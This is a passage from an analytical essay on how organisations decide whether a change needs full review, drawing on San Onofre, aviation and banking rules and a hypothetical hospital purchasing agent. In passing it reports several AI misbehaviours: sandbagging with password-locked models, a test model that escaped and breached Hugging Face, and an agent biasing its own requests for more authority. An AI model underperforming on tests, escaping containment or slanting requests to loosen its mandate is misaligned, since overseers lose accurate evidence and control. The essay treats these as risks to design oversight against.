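The operator's classification is easier to defend in the dispute that preceded the closure of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, needed to replace the steam generators in two reactors. Steam generators are large heat exchangers in which thousands of tubes carry heat from the reactor to make steam. In 2006 the company told the NRC that it intended to replace the generators under section 50.59, without a licence amendment.

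Fairewinds, in an analysis on the website of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, wrote that Edison had told the NRC the replacement generators would follow the same design specifications as the old ones. It called this a strategic decision to avoid a more thorough review. The inspector general's chronology is less damning. The 2006 briefing document said that the generators would have the same height and upper diameter, with no increase in the plant's power, but it also listed a different tube alloy, redesigned anti-vibration bars, and 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350.

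Edison's engineers settled most of the classification during screening, before they reached the eight questions. They recorded physical differences of this kind but sent only three matters on for full evaluation, all concerning methods of analysis, such as replacing one computer program with another. They therefore marked the first seven questions, which cover physical changes, as not applicable. They answered no to the eighth, about methods, and concluded that the company needed no amendment.

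On 31 January 2012, about a year after workers finished installing the new generators in Unit 3, a tube leaked and operators shut the reactor down. Inspectors found unexpected wear in both Unit 2 and Unit 3. In Unit 3, some tubes had rubbed against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the NRC later blamed vibration caused by the design modifications. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close both reactors permanently. The NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation* notes that the agency had not yet decided by then whether Unit 2 could restart.

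NRC staff had a chance to question the classification in 2009, when three inspectors reviewed 35 items at San Onofre, including the Unit 2 steam generator package, and found nothing significant. One of them recalled spending two or three days on the package. It was roughly his second inspection of this type, and the NRC had no formal training course for it. After the closure, the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the package and found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison had not listed in its screening.

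The NRC did not settle whether Edison had needed an amendment. A special inspection team decided in 2012 that the changes of method it had examined did not require one, but cited Edison for a minor violation because its written reasons were incorrect. The inspector general disputed part of that decision because the rule allows a new method if the NRC has approved it for the "intended" application, and the team had relied on approvals for "similar" applications at other plants. The team's leader still thought no amendment was necessary. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because of possible gaps in the screening. A former deputy administrator of the NRC region thought Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would have rejected the design.

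Edison's strongest defence is that its choice was ordinary. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under section 50.59 since 1989, and only six had done so after a licence amendment. It would also be unfair to judge the classification by the leak, because Edison did not know about the vibration problem when it classified the change. The NRC eventually cited it for failing to verify the design properly. Industry guidance describes section 50.59 as a threshold for regulatory review, not a final determination of safety, so a company can classify a change correctly and still install a bad component.

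That defence doesn't explain the unlisted methods or the thin reasons, which were faults in the package before any tube leaked. Most plants did the same, which may mean that replacing steam generators is usually a minor matter, or that the whole industry had become used to treating a very large component change as minor. In March 2015, NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* reported that staff were clarifying the guidance on section 50.59 and preparing more training for the agency's reviewers.

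### Choosing a change that stays below the trigger

Besides choosing a convenient description of a change, as Boeing's employees did, a proposer can choose a different change that has much the same effect but falls outside the rule. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this kind of conduct "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. Their definition covers only conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose, and brings some economic benefit to whoever does it.

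Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system. An organisation that wants the system to behave differently could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, or guide it with written instructions and perhaps a few examples, which Yew and colleagues call prompt-tuning. They suggest that an organisation might choose prompt-tuning so that it can argue it has not made a substantial modification, even if the effect is the same.

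This is a hypothesis about what firms might do. Yew and colleagues say there is little documentation of avoision under the Act so far, and that the courts may rule out some of the strategies they describe. They rely largely on older cases from other fields. Chrysler, for example, imported a vehicle as a passenger car to get a lower tax, then removed the rear seats so it would count as a light truck under less burdensome environmental rules.

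The technical premise is still plausible, since an edit to a prompt was enough to make Grok ignore certain sources without retraining. Companies also have innocent reasons to prefer editing a prompt to retraining, because it is cheaper, quicker and easy to undo. An auditor therefore can't infer from a company's choice of prompt-tuning that it was avoiding the law.

If a trigger for review names a technique, staff can avoid it by using a different one. Suppose the hospital's list of major changes includes "retraining the model" but not "changing its instructions". Staff could then tell the agent in its prompt to accept substitute products without asking anyone, which would increase its independence without triggering a review. If the hospital instead listed the result, "the agent may accept substitutes without a person's agreement", the change would need review whichever technique staff used.

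Test results can also be manipulated. Some duties in the Act depend on a model's test scores, and Yew and colleagues point out that developers could select benchmarks that make a model look less capable. They also cite research in which fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and Claude performed differently on a test depending on whether the prompt contained a password. If the proposer chooses the tests as well as the change's classification, the panel has little independent information.

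### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to have someone outside the project, who gains nothing from an early launch, decide whether the change is major. Yew and colleagues recommend something similar for the AI Act. They criticise a "self-grading loophole" and suggest that independent third parties assess risk. However, an outsider knows less about the project than its team does, and learning about it delays the decision. The Act's drafters wanted to limit third-party assessment at first because certifiers still lacked experience.

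The person who classifies a change also has to be independent of its proposer in practice. Boeing's authorised representative was supposed to act for the FAA but worked for Boeing. Even an independent classifier who reads only the proposer's summary will tend to repeat the proposer's mistakes. The FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the manual was independent of Boeing but had an outdated idea of the system. The hospital's classifier should therefore see the agent's actual settings before and after the change, including its instructions and permissions, as well as the form.

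Sampling audits take less work, because an auditor checks only some of the changes that staff have called minor. Suppose the hospital makes 200 such changes a year, four of which are actually major, and an auditor checks 20 at random. The sample has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. If the auditor recognises a misclassified change only half the time, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 19%. An auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on changes to money, tools and instructions, much as NRC inspectors choose the items most relevant to safety.

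San Onofre is a warning about the second of those percentages, because the inspectors selected the right package and still missed its faults. Audits also often come late. The 2009 inspection took place at about the time workers began to install the Unit 2 generators, when acting on a finding would already have been very expensive. A late audit is more useful for an AI system, because staff can often restore an old prompt or remove a tool within minutes, but it can't recover confidential emails that the agent has already sent.

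Requiring written reasons, as section 50.59 does, is easier still, but it adds paperwork to every change, including obvious ones, which was MARPA's complaint about the FAA's draft circular. A short form with a few factual questions would reduce that burden. But reasons are useful only if somebody reads them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that NRC staff had reviewed only five of the 21 updates to plants' safety reports it examined within the required 90 days. Only two of the reviews mentioned the operators' records of changes made under section 50.59. Two project managers said that the work was a low priority.

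The remaining option is to treat a change as major unless the proposer shows that it is minor. This helps when the evidence is incomplete, as it was at San Onofre, because gaps count against the proposer. But it will produce more false alarms than the other remedies. Reviewers will spend time on trivial changes, and some useful small improvements won't happen because nobody wants to prove that they are harmless. It also gives proposers more reason to describe a change so that it looks minor. Boeing's employees already wanted to avoid extra certification work, and a heavier burden of proof would have strengthened that motive. Someone other than the proposer also has to judge whether the proof is good enough, so this remedy still requires some independent classification.

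The hospital doesn't need to apply all four remedies to every change. It could let staff classify routine changes with a one-line reason, and have an auditor sample them. Someone outside the purchasing department would classify any change to the agent's spending limit, tools, data, model, instructions or number of sites, and would treat it as major unless the evidence showed otherwise. Most of the extra work would then fall on a small number of proposals. Staff could still mislabel a change to the agent's instructions as routine maintenance, so the auditor should compare the settings directly.

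### When an AI system drafts the change request

The purchasing agent might draft a request to raise its own limit to 8,000 euros because it often has to wait for signatures. There is little published evidence about how such requests turn out, but the aviation and nuclear cases suggest several problems.

The agent could write a biased request without any desire for power. If its developers trained it to complete purchases quickly, it may give more weight to delays than to the errors that signatures prevent. If it also learns from which requests people approve, it may come to favor wording that gets approval, much as Boeing's employees favored "an addition to Speed Trim". Nobody would have told it to mislead the panel, and there might be no meeting minutes showing why it chose those words.

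Written reasons would also become weaker evidence if an AI system wrote them. A manager who writes two pages on why a change is minor has at least thought about it, but an AI system can produce two fluent pages in seconds, whether the proposal is good or bad. It can also produce far more requests than a person would, which would tire the panel.

A second AI system could classify an agent's requests, but this check is only partly independent if both use the same model, since they may share the same blind spots. The check is weaker still if the second system reads only the agent's own text, because the agent could then influence the classification through its choice of words.

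AI drafting also has advantages. The inspector general found 14 changes of method missing from Edison's screening by comparing it with the plant's safety report, and software could do much of that comparison before anyone submits a request. An AI system could also list every setting that a proposal would alter, including ones a busy manager would forget. The hospital could use it for this work and still forbid it to choose the classification. A named employee would check the request against a settings record that the agent can't edit, and would answer for the request's accuracy. Any request from the agent that would loosen its own mandate would go to the panel unless a pre-approved change covered it.

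## What happens when many small changes each fall below the threshold?

A large change can escape review even when nobody misdescribes anything. Suppose the hospital treats a rise of up to 10% in its purchasing agent's spending limit as minor, so the purchasing manager can make it alone. The limit starts at 5,000 euros. Because a few orders wait for a signature every month, the manager raises the limit by 10% each month and records the rise accurately. After a year the limit has more than tripled to about 15,700 euros (5,000 × 1.1¹²) without the panel meeting.

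If the manager had asked for 15,700 euros at the start, the request would have gone to the panel. The rule also doesn't restrict how often staff may raise the limit, so the limit has no upper bound. Weekly rises of 10% would take it to about 710,000 euros within a year. An auditor would find no misclassified change, since each rise was minor under the rule.

A manager could do this deliberately to avoid the panel, but this one only wanted to clear a queue. A remedy that required proof of bad intent therefore wouldn't help.

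### Three possible repairs

The hospital could keep a cumulative ledger of changes since the last full approval. For a spending limit, the ledger only has to record the current limit and the one the panel last approved. Suppose any rise that would take the limit more than 25% above the approved figure counts as major. The first monthly rise brings the limit to 5,500 euros and the second to 6,050, which is 21% above the approved figure. The third would bring it to 6,655, or 33.1% above, so it goes to the panel. Staff cannot raise the limit above 6,250 euros without the panel, however many steps they take.

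The ledger should compare the two limits rather than add up the percentages. Twelve successive rises of 10% sum to 120%, but they increase the limit by 214%.

Another repair is to count only recent changes. Suppose the hospital caps the total rise over any three months at 35%. Three monthly rises compound to 33.1%, so no change ever goes to the panel, and the limit still reaches 15,700 euros. A stricter cap would catch this pattern, but even with a cap of 25%, staff could raise the limit by 25% every quarter and reach about 12,200 euros in a year. A window helps against a sudden burst of changes because it restricts how fast the limit grows, but the limit can still rise indefinitely over time.

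The third repair is to let the whole mandate expire each year unless the panel renews it. The panel would then see the 15,700-euro limit, but about nine months later than with the ledger. By then the hospital may have reassigned the people who used to sign orders, and the manager can argue that a return to 5,000 euros would cause chaos. The renewal form also has to compare the new limit with the original 5,000 euros, because next to the previous month's limit of about 14,300 euros it looks like just another 10% rise.

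| Rule added to the 10% threshold | First panel review | Limit in force at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 15,700 euros after a year |
| Ledger, 25% above the approved limit | Third rise | 6,050 euros |
| Three-month window, 35% | Never | 15,700 euros after a year |
| Yearly expiry | After twelve months | 15,700 euros |

Expiry is still worth having because it can reveal problems that no ledger records, such as a setting someone changed without logging it or a manager who has started signing orders without reading them. It works only if the mandate lapses when the panel fails to act. If the agent carries on anyway, or if the panel renews forty mandates in one afternoon, the expiry date has very little effect. The hospital could use a ledger for changes it can count and yearly expiry for what the ledger misses.

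### How aviation counts earlier changes

US aviation had a similar problem with aircraft designs. The FAA adopted its present approach in a 2000 rule because, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), "incremental design approval changes accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

Under section 21.101 of the FAA's regulations, a design change and the areas it affects must generally meet current safety standards. They may meet older standards instead if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", a category separate from major and minor. When deciding this, the FAA must consider the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes" (eCFR, August 2026).

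The FAA's guidance *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives the example of an applicant who wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5% after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. Because neither earlier increase led to an update of the safety standards that applied, the applicant must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%. The same guidance lists a rise of less than 5% in a small aeroplane's maximum take-off weight as normally not significant, so for a small aeroplane, the two earlier increases could each have been classed as not significant.

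Some cumulative effects are easy to measure, such as changes in weight, engine thrust and fuselage length. An applicant who plans to reach a result through a sequence of changes should say so in the first application, and the FAA then classifies the first change on the basis of the whole sequence. If the FAA later discovers that an application is part of such a sequence, it re-evaluates the related changes together.

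Minor design changes automatically count as not significant under this system, so the FAA looks at the accumulated total only when somebody proposes a major change. The hospital shouldn't copy this feature. All twelve of the purchasing manager's rises were minor, so under an equivalent rule nobody would have added them up until somebody proposed a major change, which might have taken years. The hospital's ledger therefore has to count minor changes and be able to trigger a review by itself.

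### When the baseline may be reset

The ledger must record the total rise since the last version that the panel fully approved. If staff measured from last month's version, every rise would be 10% and none would reach the 25% threshold. The panel has not seen the intermediate versions, so using one as the baseline would treat unreviewed changes as approved.

The FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an order to the agency's staff, describes the same pattern in aircraft. Each model in a series may differ little from the one before, yet the last may differ considerably from the original. Under the order, staff count cumulative effects from the last update to the safety standards for the area the change affects. An ordinary approval doesn't restart the count.

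The applicants' guidance gives an example of an imaginary aircraft with three models. The FAA approved the X-200 as a change to the X-100, and then the X-300 as a change to the X-200. But the standard for damage tolerance, meaning how well a damaged structure holds up, is still the version that applied to the X-100. An applicant changing the X-300 must therefore examine how both earlier changes affected damage tolerance. Other parts of the aircraft may have a much more recent baseline.

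The hospital also needs a separate baseline for each part of the agent's mandate. Suppose the agent's spending limit has drifted up to 6,050 euros by June, when the panel meets to approve an email tool. If the panel's approval covers "the agent as currently configured", 6,050 euros becomes the new baseline for the limit, although nobody discussed spending. A proposer who understood this could use a popular request to get an unpopular drift approved. A better rule would reset the baseline for a part of the mandate only if the panel had seen how that part differed from its old baseline and had voted on the change. Under that rule, the June meeting would set a new baseline for the email tool without changing the one for the spending limit.

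Several other events should not reset anything:

- An auditor's sample finds no errors.
- The supplier gives the software a new version number.
- A certain amount of time passes.
- The panel refuses a proposal, in which case the earlier minor changes stay on the ledger.

If the panel lowers the limit to 4,000 euros because the agent has made mistakes, 4,000 has to become the new baseline. Otherwise staff could raise the limit to 6,250 euros, an increase of 56%, without asking the panel. But if the purchasing manager lowers it to 4,000 for a quiet month, the baseline can stay at 5,000, because the panel has already approved that limit.

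The baseline also has to be an exact configuration. The FAA warns that aircraft model names are business decisions, so very different aircraft can share a name and nearly identical ones can have different names. Software names are no more dependable, so the hospital should store the agent's settings, its instructions, and the precise version of the model.

Whoever approves a change should also find out at the time how to reverse it. Under the FAA's guidance, removing an approved modification may itself be a significant change if the applicant didn't prepare removal instructions at the start. Lowering an AI system's spending limit takes seconds, but someone then has to sign orders above the new limit.

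Even with correct baselines, the panel can approve a large increase in stages. Suppose it approves the third rise, to 6,655 euros, and the monthly rises continue. The ledger will trigger another review at the sixth, ninth and twelfth rises. If the panel approves each time, the limit will end the year at about 15,700 euros, after four approvals of 33.1% each. This is much better than no review, since the panel has four chances to stop the increases. But its members should see the original limit of 5,000 euros at every review, as well as the current baseline, so they know how much the limit has already risen.

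### The rule against splitting a change to a bank's model

European banks may, with a supervisor's permission, use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The estimates determine a bank's risk-weighted exposure, a total in which riskier loans count for more, and a higher total means the bank needs more capital. A bank therefore has a financial reason to prefer model changes that lower the total.

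The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets out which changes to a bank's credit risk model need permission. Some need it regardless of their size. Others need it if they lower the risk-weighted exposure for credit risk by 1.5% across the banking group, or by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. If a change doesn't need permission but lowers the figure for those loans by at least 5%, the bank must give two months' notice. It can report most other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

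These thresholds have the same weakness as the hospital's 10% rule, because the bank compares the figures just before and just after each change. Four unrelated changes that each lower a model's figure by 4.9% would together lower it by about 18%. The supervisor might hear of them only afterwards, as long as none is on the list of changes that always need notice or permission and the effect on the whole group stays small.

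The regulation deals with part of this problem by forbidding a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones. If the bank is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the highest category that might apply. But the 2014 text doesn't explain how to tell whether several small changes are separate or parts of one larger change.

In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts such technical rules, published a clearer version in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes*. The draft would require a bank to assess modifications to the same model together if they are of the same nature or made at the same time. For example, if a bank changed how its model treats money recovered from collateral, first for some types of collateral and later for others, it would have to treat this as one change and add up the effects. The draft needs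 the Commission's endorsement to become law.

The draft makes an exception for a change that takes longer than a year to carry out. If splitting the change makes the work more efficient, the bank may apply the thresholds to each part separately, under a phased plan it has reported to the supervisor. The FAA is stricter about planned sequences, since it judges all the steps together. A hospital panel would learn more under the FAA's approach, because it would decide on the final limit and not only the first step.

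The EBA also wants fewer changes to need permission. It found that the number of applications had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models, so the draft shortens the list of changes that need permission whatever their size. More cases will then depend on the percentage thresholds, so it will be more important that banks can't split a change to stay below them.

Under the draft, if one change affects several models, the bank checks the 1.5% threshold separately for each. A change that lowered the group's total by 1.4% through each of three models, or 4.2% altogether, would not reach the threshold.

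For the hospital, the "same nature" test would work well on the spending limit. Twelve rises in one limit are of the same nature, so staff would have to assess them as a single rise of 214%. The test would work less well if staff raised the limit in January, removed a weekly report in March and relaxed a check on suppliers in May. These changes differ in kind and timing, but each gives the agent more freedom. Only a ledger that covers the whole mandate would show all three to the same people.

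### Using up a share of the remaining margin

Some rules are meant to prevent drift by setting a maximum and restricting each change to a fraction of the remaining margin. Suppose the panel decides that the agent's spending limit must never exceed 15,000 euros. The current limit is 5,000, which leaves a margin of 10,000. Staff may make any change alone if it uses no more than 10% of the remaining margin.

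The first rise can then be 1,000 euros, the second 900 and the third 810. After *n* rises the margin is 10,000 × 0.9ⁿ euros. This never reaches zero, so staff can never cross the 15,000-euro line this way, but they can still use up most of the margin. After seven changes only 48% of it is left and the limit has gone from 5,000 to about 10,200 euros. After 22 changes less than a tenth of the margin remains.

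Whether this is acceptable depends on what the margin is for. If all limits up to 15,000 euros are equally safe, the panel has lost nothing. But people usually leave a margin because they aren't sure where the danger begins, or because they expect surprises. The hospital might have chosen 15,000 euros because an error of that size would be painful but affordable, with room for a price rise or a second error in the same week. Seven small decisions would then have used up half that protection, although nobody had decided the hospital could do without it.

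The flaw is again that the baseline moves, because each step is measured as a share of the margin left by the previous steps. If the rule instead capped all minor changes together at 10% of the margin the panel approved, staff could raise the limit to 6,000 euros before having to ask the panel.

### Why adding up sizes fails when changes interact

A ledger works well for one number, but most mandates have several, and the effects of changing them multiply. Suppose the agent may place up to 400 orders a month on its own, each worth up to 5,000 euros, so it can commit at most 2 million euros a month. Staff raise both limits by 20%. Neither change reaches the ledger's 25% threshold, but the agent can now commit 2.88 million euros a month, 44% more than before. The hospital can fix this by adding a line to the ledger for the total the agent can commit each month.

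The effects of changes to safeguards are harder to add up. Suppose the ordering system flags possible duplicate orders, and a manager also reads a daily list of everything the agent has bought. Each check independently catches 90% of duplicates, so only 1% get past both. In April the IT department switches off the flag because it slows the system down and the manager reads the list anyway. The share of duplicates that get through rises to 10%. In September the manager, who assumes that the system flags duplicates, stops reading the list, and every duplicate now gets through. Either change alone would have raised the share from 1% to 10%, so adding the two effects gives only 19%.

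Both decisions were reasonable given what each person believed. A ledger that recorded only the size of each change, measured separately against the baseline, would have been badly wrong about their combined effect. OpenAI's sycophantic update may have had a similar cause. Tools that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination.

Aviation regulators also face this problem. Different companies can get approval for separate modifications to the same aircraft, and the FAA notes that some of these may be incompatible because nobody originally meant to use them together. A further design change that resolves the incompatibility can itself be a major change. The agency also asks applicants to sort proposed changes into related and unrelated groups. A longer fuselage, a higher weight and more powerful engines are related if the aim is to carry more passengers, while new cockpit electronics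 would usually be unrelated.

This sorting depends on knowing how the parts affect each other. At the hospital, the IT department wanted a faster system and the manager wanted a shorter working day, so anyone who grouped the changes by purpose would have separated them. Testing every combination isn't realistic either. Twelve changes make 66 pairs, and the hospital makes roughly 200 minor changes a year, which make 19,900.

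Staff can instead test the complete current version against the complete baseline version, on the same cases. This can show that there is a problem, but not which combination of changes caused it. The hospital could also send the panel the whole list of changes after every twenty minor changes to the agent's instructions, tools, data or safeguards, even if no measured result has changed. Twenty is arbitrary, but with a count, nobody has to estimate how much each change matters, which is what people get wrong when changes interact.

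Comparing with the baseline also makes slow deterioration easier to see. Suppose the agent gets 380 of 400 test cases right, and staff then edit its instructions. The new version fails ten cases it used to pass and passes six it used to fail, so the score drops by one percentage point. If the edit made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 45% of the time, so staff could fairly conclude that the test gives no meaningful evidence of a decline. If each of ten successive edits lowers the score by one point, every drop looks like noise when compared with the previous version. But comparing the latest version with the baseline shows a fall from 95% to 85%, which is very hard to dismiss as chance.

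### Quinn's self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which every step seems reasonable and the result is terrible. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings.

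Taking the money seems sensible each week, since he gets richer and feels no worse. But at the highest settings he is in such pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to 0. He would never have chosen this result at the start, yet he could not identify any step that was clearly a mistake. Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there.

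The purchasing manager is in a similar position. Each rise has an obvious benefit because it shortens the queue that month. It also slightly increases the loss if something goes wrong, but in most months nothing does. A manager who weighs each rise separately may therefore approve all twelve. The 25% ledger is a stopping point of the kind Quinn recommended, but it is less strict because the panel may still decide to go on.

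The comparison is imperfect because the hospital can lower the spending limit again, whereas the man can't turn down the device. His final position is also terrible by assumption, while a limit of 15,700 euros might be sensible for a large hospital. Quinn's puzzle gives no reason to think that gradual expansion usually ends badly, but it does show that sound decisions about single steps aren't evidence that the total is acceptable. Somebody therefore has to assess the total separately.

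### Is gradual expansion how trust is earned?

A defender of the monthly rises could say that organisations treat people the same way. A new buyer starts with a low limit and gets a higher one after doing well. Giving an agent a little more room each time it performs well seems much safer than one large jump, and sending every third rise to a panel penalises the agent for a good record.

The defender is right that small steps are safer than large ones. If the agent starts to make mistakes at 6,000 euros, the hospital will lose less than it would have at 15,000. But in the example, the manager raised the limit each month because orders were waiting, and would have done so whether or not the agent's earlier orders had been good. A new buyer's manager normally decides on each increase, and most auditors would worry about a buyer whose limit tripled without any senior person noticing.

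The agent's record may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the agent drafts about 30 orders a month above 5,000 euros, and six of them fall between 5,000 and 5,500. After the first rise, it places those six on its own, and all are correct. At the 95% confidence level, six correct orders out of six are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. The many smaller orders it placed before are also evidence, because it probably handles an order for 5,400 euros much as it handles one for 4,900. They are weaker evidence about an order for 15,000 euros, which may be for equipment instead of gloves and gives a dishonest supplier more reason to try to deceive the agent.

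The hospital does have better evidence, because a manager has been checking the larger orders. If the manager has signed 60 orders between 5,000 and 10,000 euros and never had to correct one, the error rate in that range is probably below about 5%, provided the manager really read them. The hospital can collect this evidence before it gives the agent any more freedom. The panel would then decide whether 5% is low enough.

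The panel could therefore keep the small steps and still decide where they end. In one meeting, it could approve a schedule that raises the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 euros in four steps. Each step would require a set number of checked orders, and a serious error would return the limit to its previous level. Staff would not need to return to the panel until the limit reached 10,000 euros.

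## Does a more capable model count as an expansion of authority?

If the hospital replaced the model behind the purchasing agent, a record of the agent's permissions and limits would stay the same. The spending limit would still be 5,000 euros, and the agent would have the same tools and data. In Shajari's terms, the old and new authority are equal. But the newer model may be able to do things with those permissions that the old one couldn't, and the panel had the old one in mind when it approved the agent.

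### The argument from capability to authority

The case for sending the new model to the panel runs as follows:

1. The panel granted permissions based on an estimate of what the agent could do with them.
2. A more capable model can do more with the same permissions.
3. The old approval therefore no longer covers the agent.

The first premise is that people rarely work through everything a permission technically allows before they approve it. Suppose the ordering system lets the agent register new suppliers. The present model can't complete the registration form, which asks for tax records and bank details, so it passes each new supplier to a clerk, who checks that the company exists. The panel has only seen the agent work this way and has never discussed registration. The newer model fills in the form itself from its first day, so the clerk no longer checks new suppliers, even though nobody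 has changed a permission.

AI developers also rely on such estimates. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol, although this adds about 20% to the computing cost. Because the model escaped from its test environment, the case isn't a clean example of an agent doing more with the same permissions, but it does show that people choose safeguards to fit an estimate of capability, and that a company with unusually good information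 can get the estimate wrong.

A more capable model can do more with the same permissions, and this is clearest when the permissions are broad. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model, Astra, that with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. An older model with permission to run code on a test server might only be able to run short scripts, while Astra might be able to use the same permission to get into other machines.

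The premise is much weaker for narrow permissions. An agent can do only what its permissions allow and its model is capable of. A more capable model may therefore be able to do more of what is permitted, and the panel never considered those additional actions. But if the agent may only order up to 100 boxes of one kind of glove from one supplier at a fixed price, the panel can consider in advance everything the permissions allow. A more capable model would then add nothing that the panel hadn't already accepted.

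If the panel approved "the purchasing agent" without naming a model, its approval still formally covers the agent after the model is replaced. But the approval has lost part of its justification, as with Shajari's trading agent after a market disruption. A more capable model therefore expands the agent's reach without expanding its authority in the sense of new permissions, and it can break an assumption on which the panel granted the existing permissions.

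### The reply that capability is not authority

A sceptic could answer that this confuses capability with authority, which organisations have good reason to keep apart. An accountant who finishes a law degree does not gain the right to sign the company's contracts, and nobody reviews their existing duties because of the degree. ExxonMobil separates an agent's capability from its permitted independence for a similar reason. On this view, if the mandate contains sound limits and the software enforces them, the hospital can install a better model without asking anyone.

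Greater competence also often makes a permission safer. Suppose the present model gets 2% of its 400 monthly orders wrong, the newer one gets 0.5% wrong, and each mistake costs 200 euros to fix. Switching to the newer model would cut the monthly cost of mistakes from 1,600 euros to 400. A rule that sends every improvement to a panel would delay this benefit, and some departments would keep a worse model to avoid the review.

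The reply is right about ordinary mistakes, which more competent models make less often. But competence doesn't help when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, for instance because a fraudster has deceived it. If the newer model registers a fake supplier without involving the clerk, it might place twenty orders of 5,000 euros before anyone notices, a loss of 100,000 euros. The replacement would save 1,200 euros a month, so the hospital would be worse off if it raised the chance of such a fraud by more than 1.2 percentage points a month. That is about one extra fraud every seven years, an increase too small for a three-month trial to rule out. The newer model might equally be better than the clerk at recognising a fake supplier, but nobody can tell just from its being more capable.

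The comparison with the accountant also fails in one respect, because replacing a model is more like hiring a different employee than training the same one. A new buyer at the hospital would not inherit the previous buyer's signing limit on the strength of that buyer's record, even if the new buyer had better qualifications. A new model can also gain ability in one area and lose it in another. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in early December 2026, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression.

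Both sides could accept a rule that treats a new model as a reason to check the old approval's assumptions. The check would take almost no time for the glove-ordering agent, but much longer for an agent with permission to run code or register suppliers. Models change often, though, and model suppliers sometimes make small updates without changing the name, so somebody has to decide how different a model must be before a check is necessary. Developers and regulators have tried to set this threshold using the computing power used in training, test scores, a model's ability to predict text, and its behaviour.

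### Training compute

In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers adopted safety policies of a type that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, delaying the model if necessary. This works only if the developer tests for the capability in time, so the policies also specified when to test again.

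AI companies' early safety frameworks mostly used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test models again. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests after every doubling. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the multiple at four, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Since the three companies were trying to measure the same thing, the spread from two to six suggests that none of them knew precisely how much extra compute makes a model dangerous.

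Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows the figure before training starts, so it can plan the tests, and the figure is hard to hide from an auditor who can see the bills. The multiple still needs a fixed baseline, for the same reason as the hospital's spending limit. If a developer released three new models in a row, each with 3.9 times the effective compute of the one before, and compared each only with its predecessor, a fourfold trigger would never apply. The third would have about 59 times the effective compute of the model that preceded all three.

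A larger problem is that capability can rise without much new compute. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early policies acknowledged this by also requiring tests after a set number of months of fine-tuning improvements, though time is a rough measure too. Anthropic has since argued that compute should only be a temporary measure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the regulatory framework the company proposed in June 2026 would first cover developers that are above a certain size and train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would later replace the compute figure with capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

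The EU uses compute for a different purpose, to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This is a reasonable way to assign these duties, but it would be a poor test of danger, because a company could fine-tune a model to ignore its safety training with a tiny fraction of that compute, and editing the model's instructions takes no training compute.

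The hospital couldn't easily use either rule. It rents its model from a supplier that may not publish the training compute, and the hospital couldn't tell from that figure whether the model can fill in a registration form.

### Test scores

A test score is closer to what the panel wants to know, but it depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model and passes on its actions. For example, the newer model might complete 62% of a set of purchasing tasks with a basic harness and 95% with one that helps it keep track of earlier steps.

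If the hospital required any model scoring above 80% to go to the panel, this model would be a minor change under the basic harness and a major one under the other. The basic harness might be fairer for comparing models from different suppliers, as long as every model used it. But an approver who wants to know what a model could do when used skilfully would look at the higher score. A rule that covers only the model would also not apply to a switch to a better harness, even if the agent could then do far more.

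Even with one harness, staff may have several defensible scores to choose from, depending, for example, on whether they count a task as completed when the model needed a second attempt. Someone who wanted to avoid review could truthfully report the lowest score.

The hospital could reduce these difficulties by choosing the harness, the cases and the score that counts before anyone knows the results, but two problems would remain. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a rule that requires review after a five-point rise could never apply to the successor of a model that scored 98%. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase further as models improve, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour at work.

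### Perplexity

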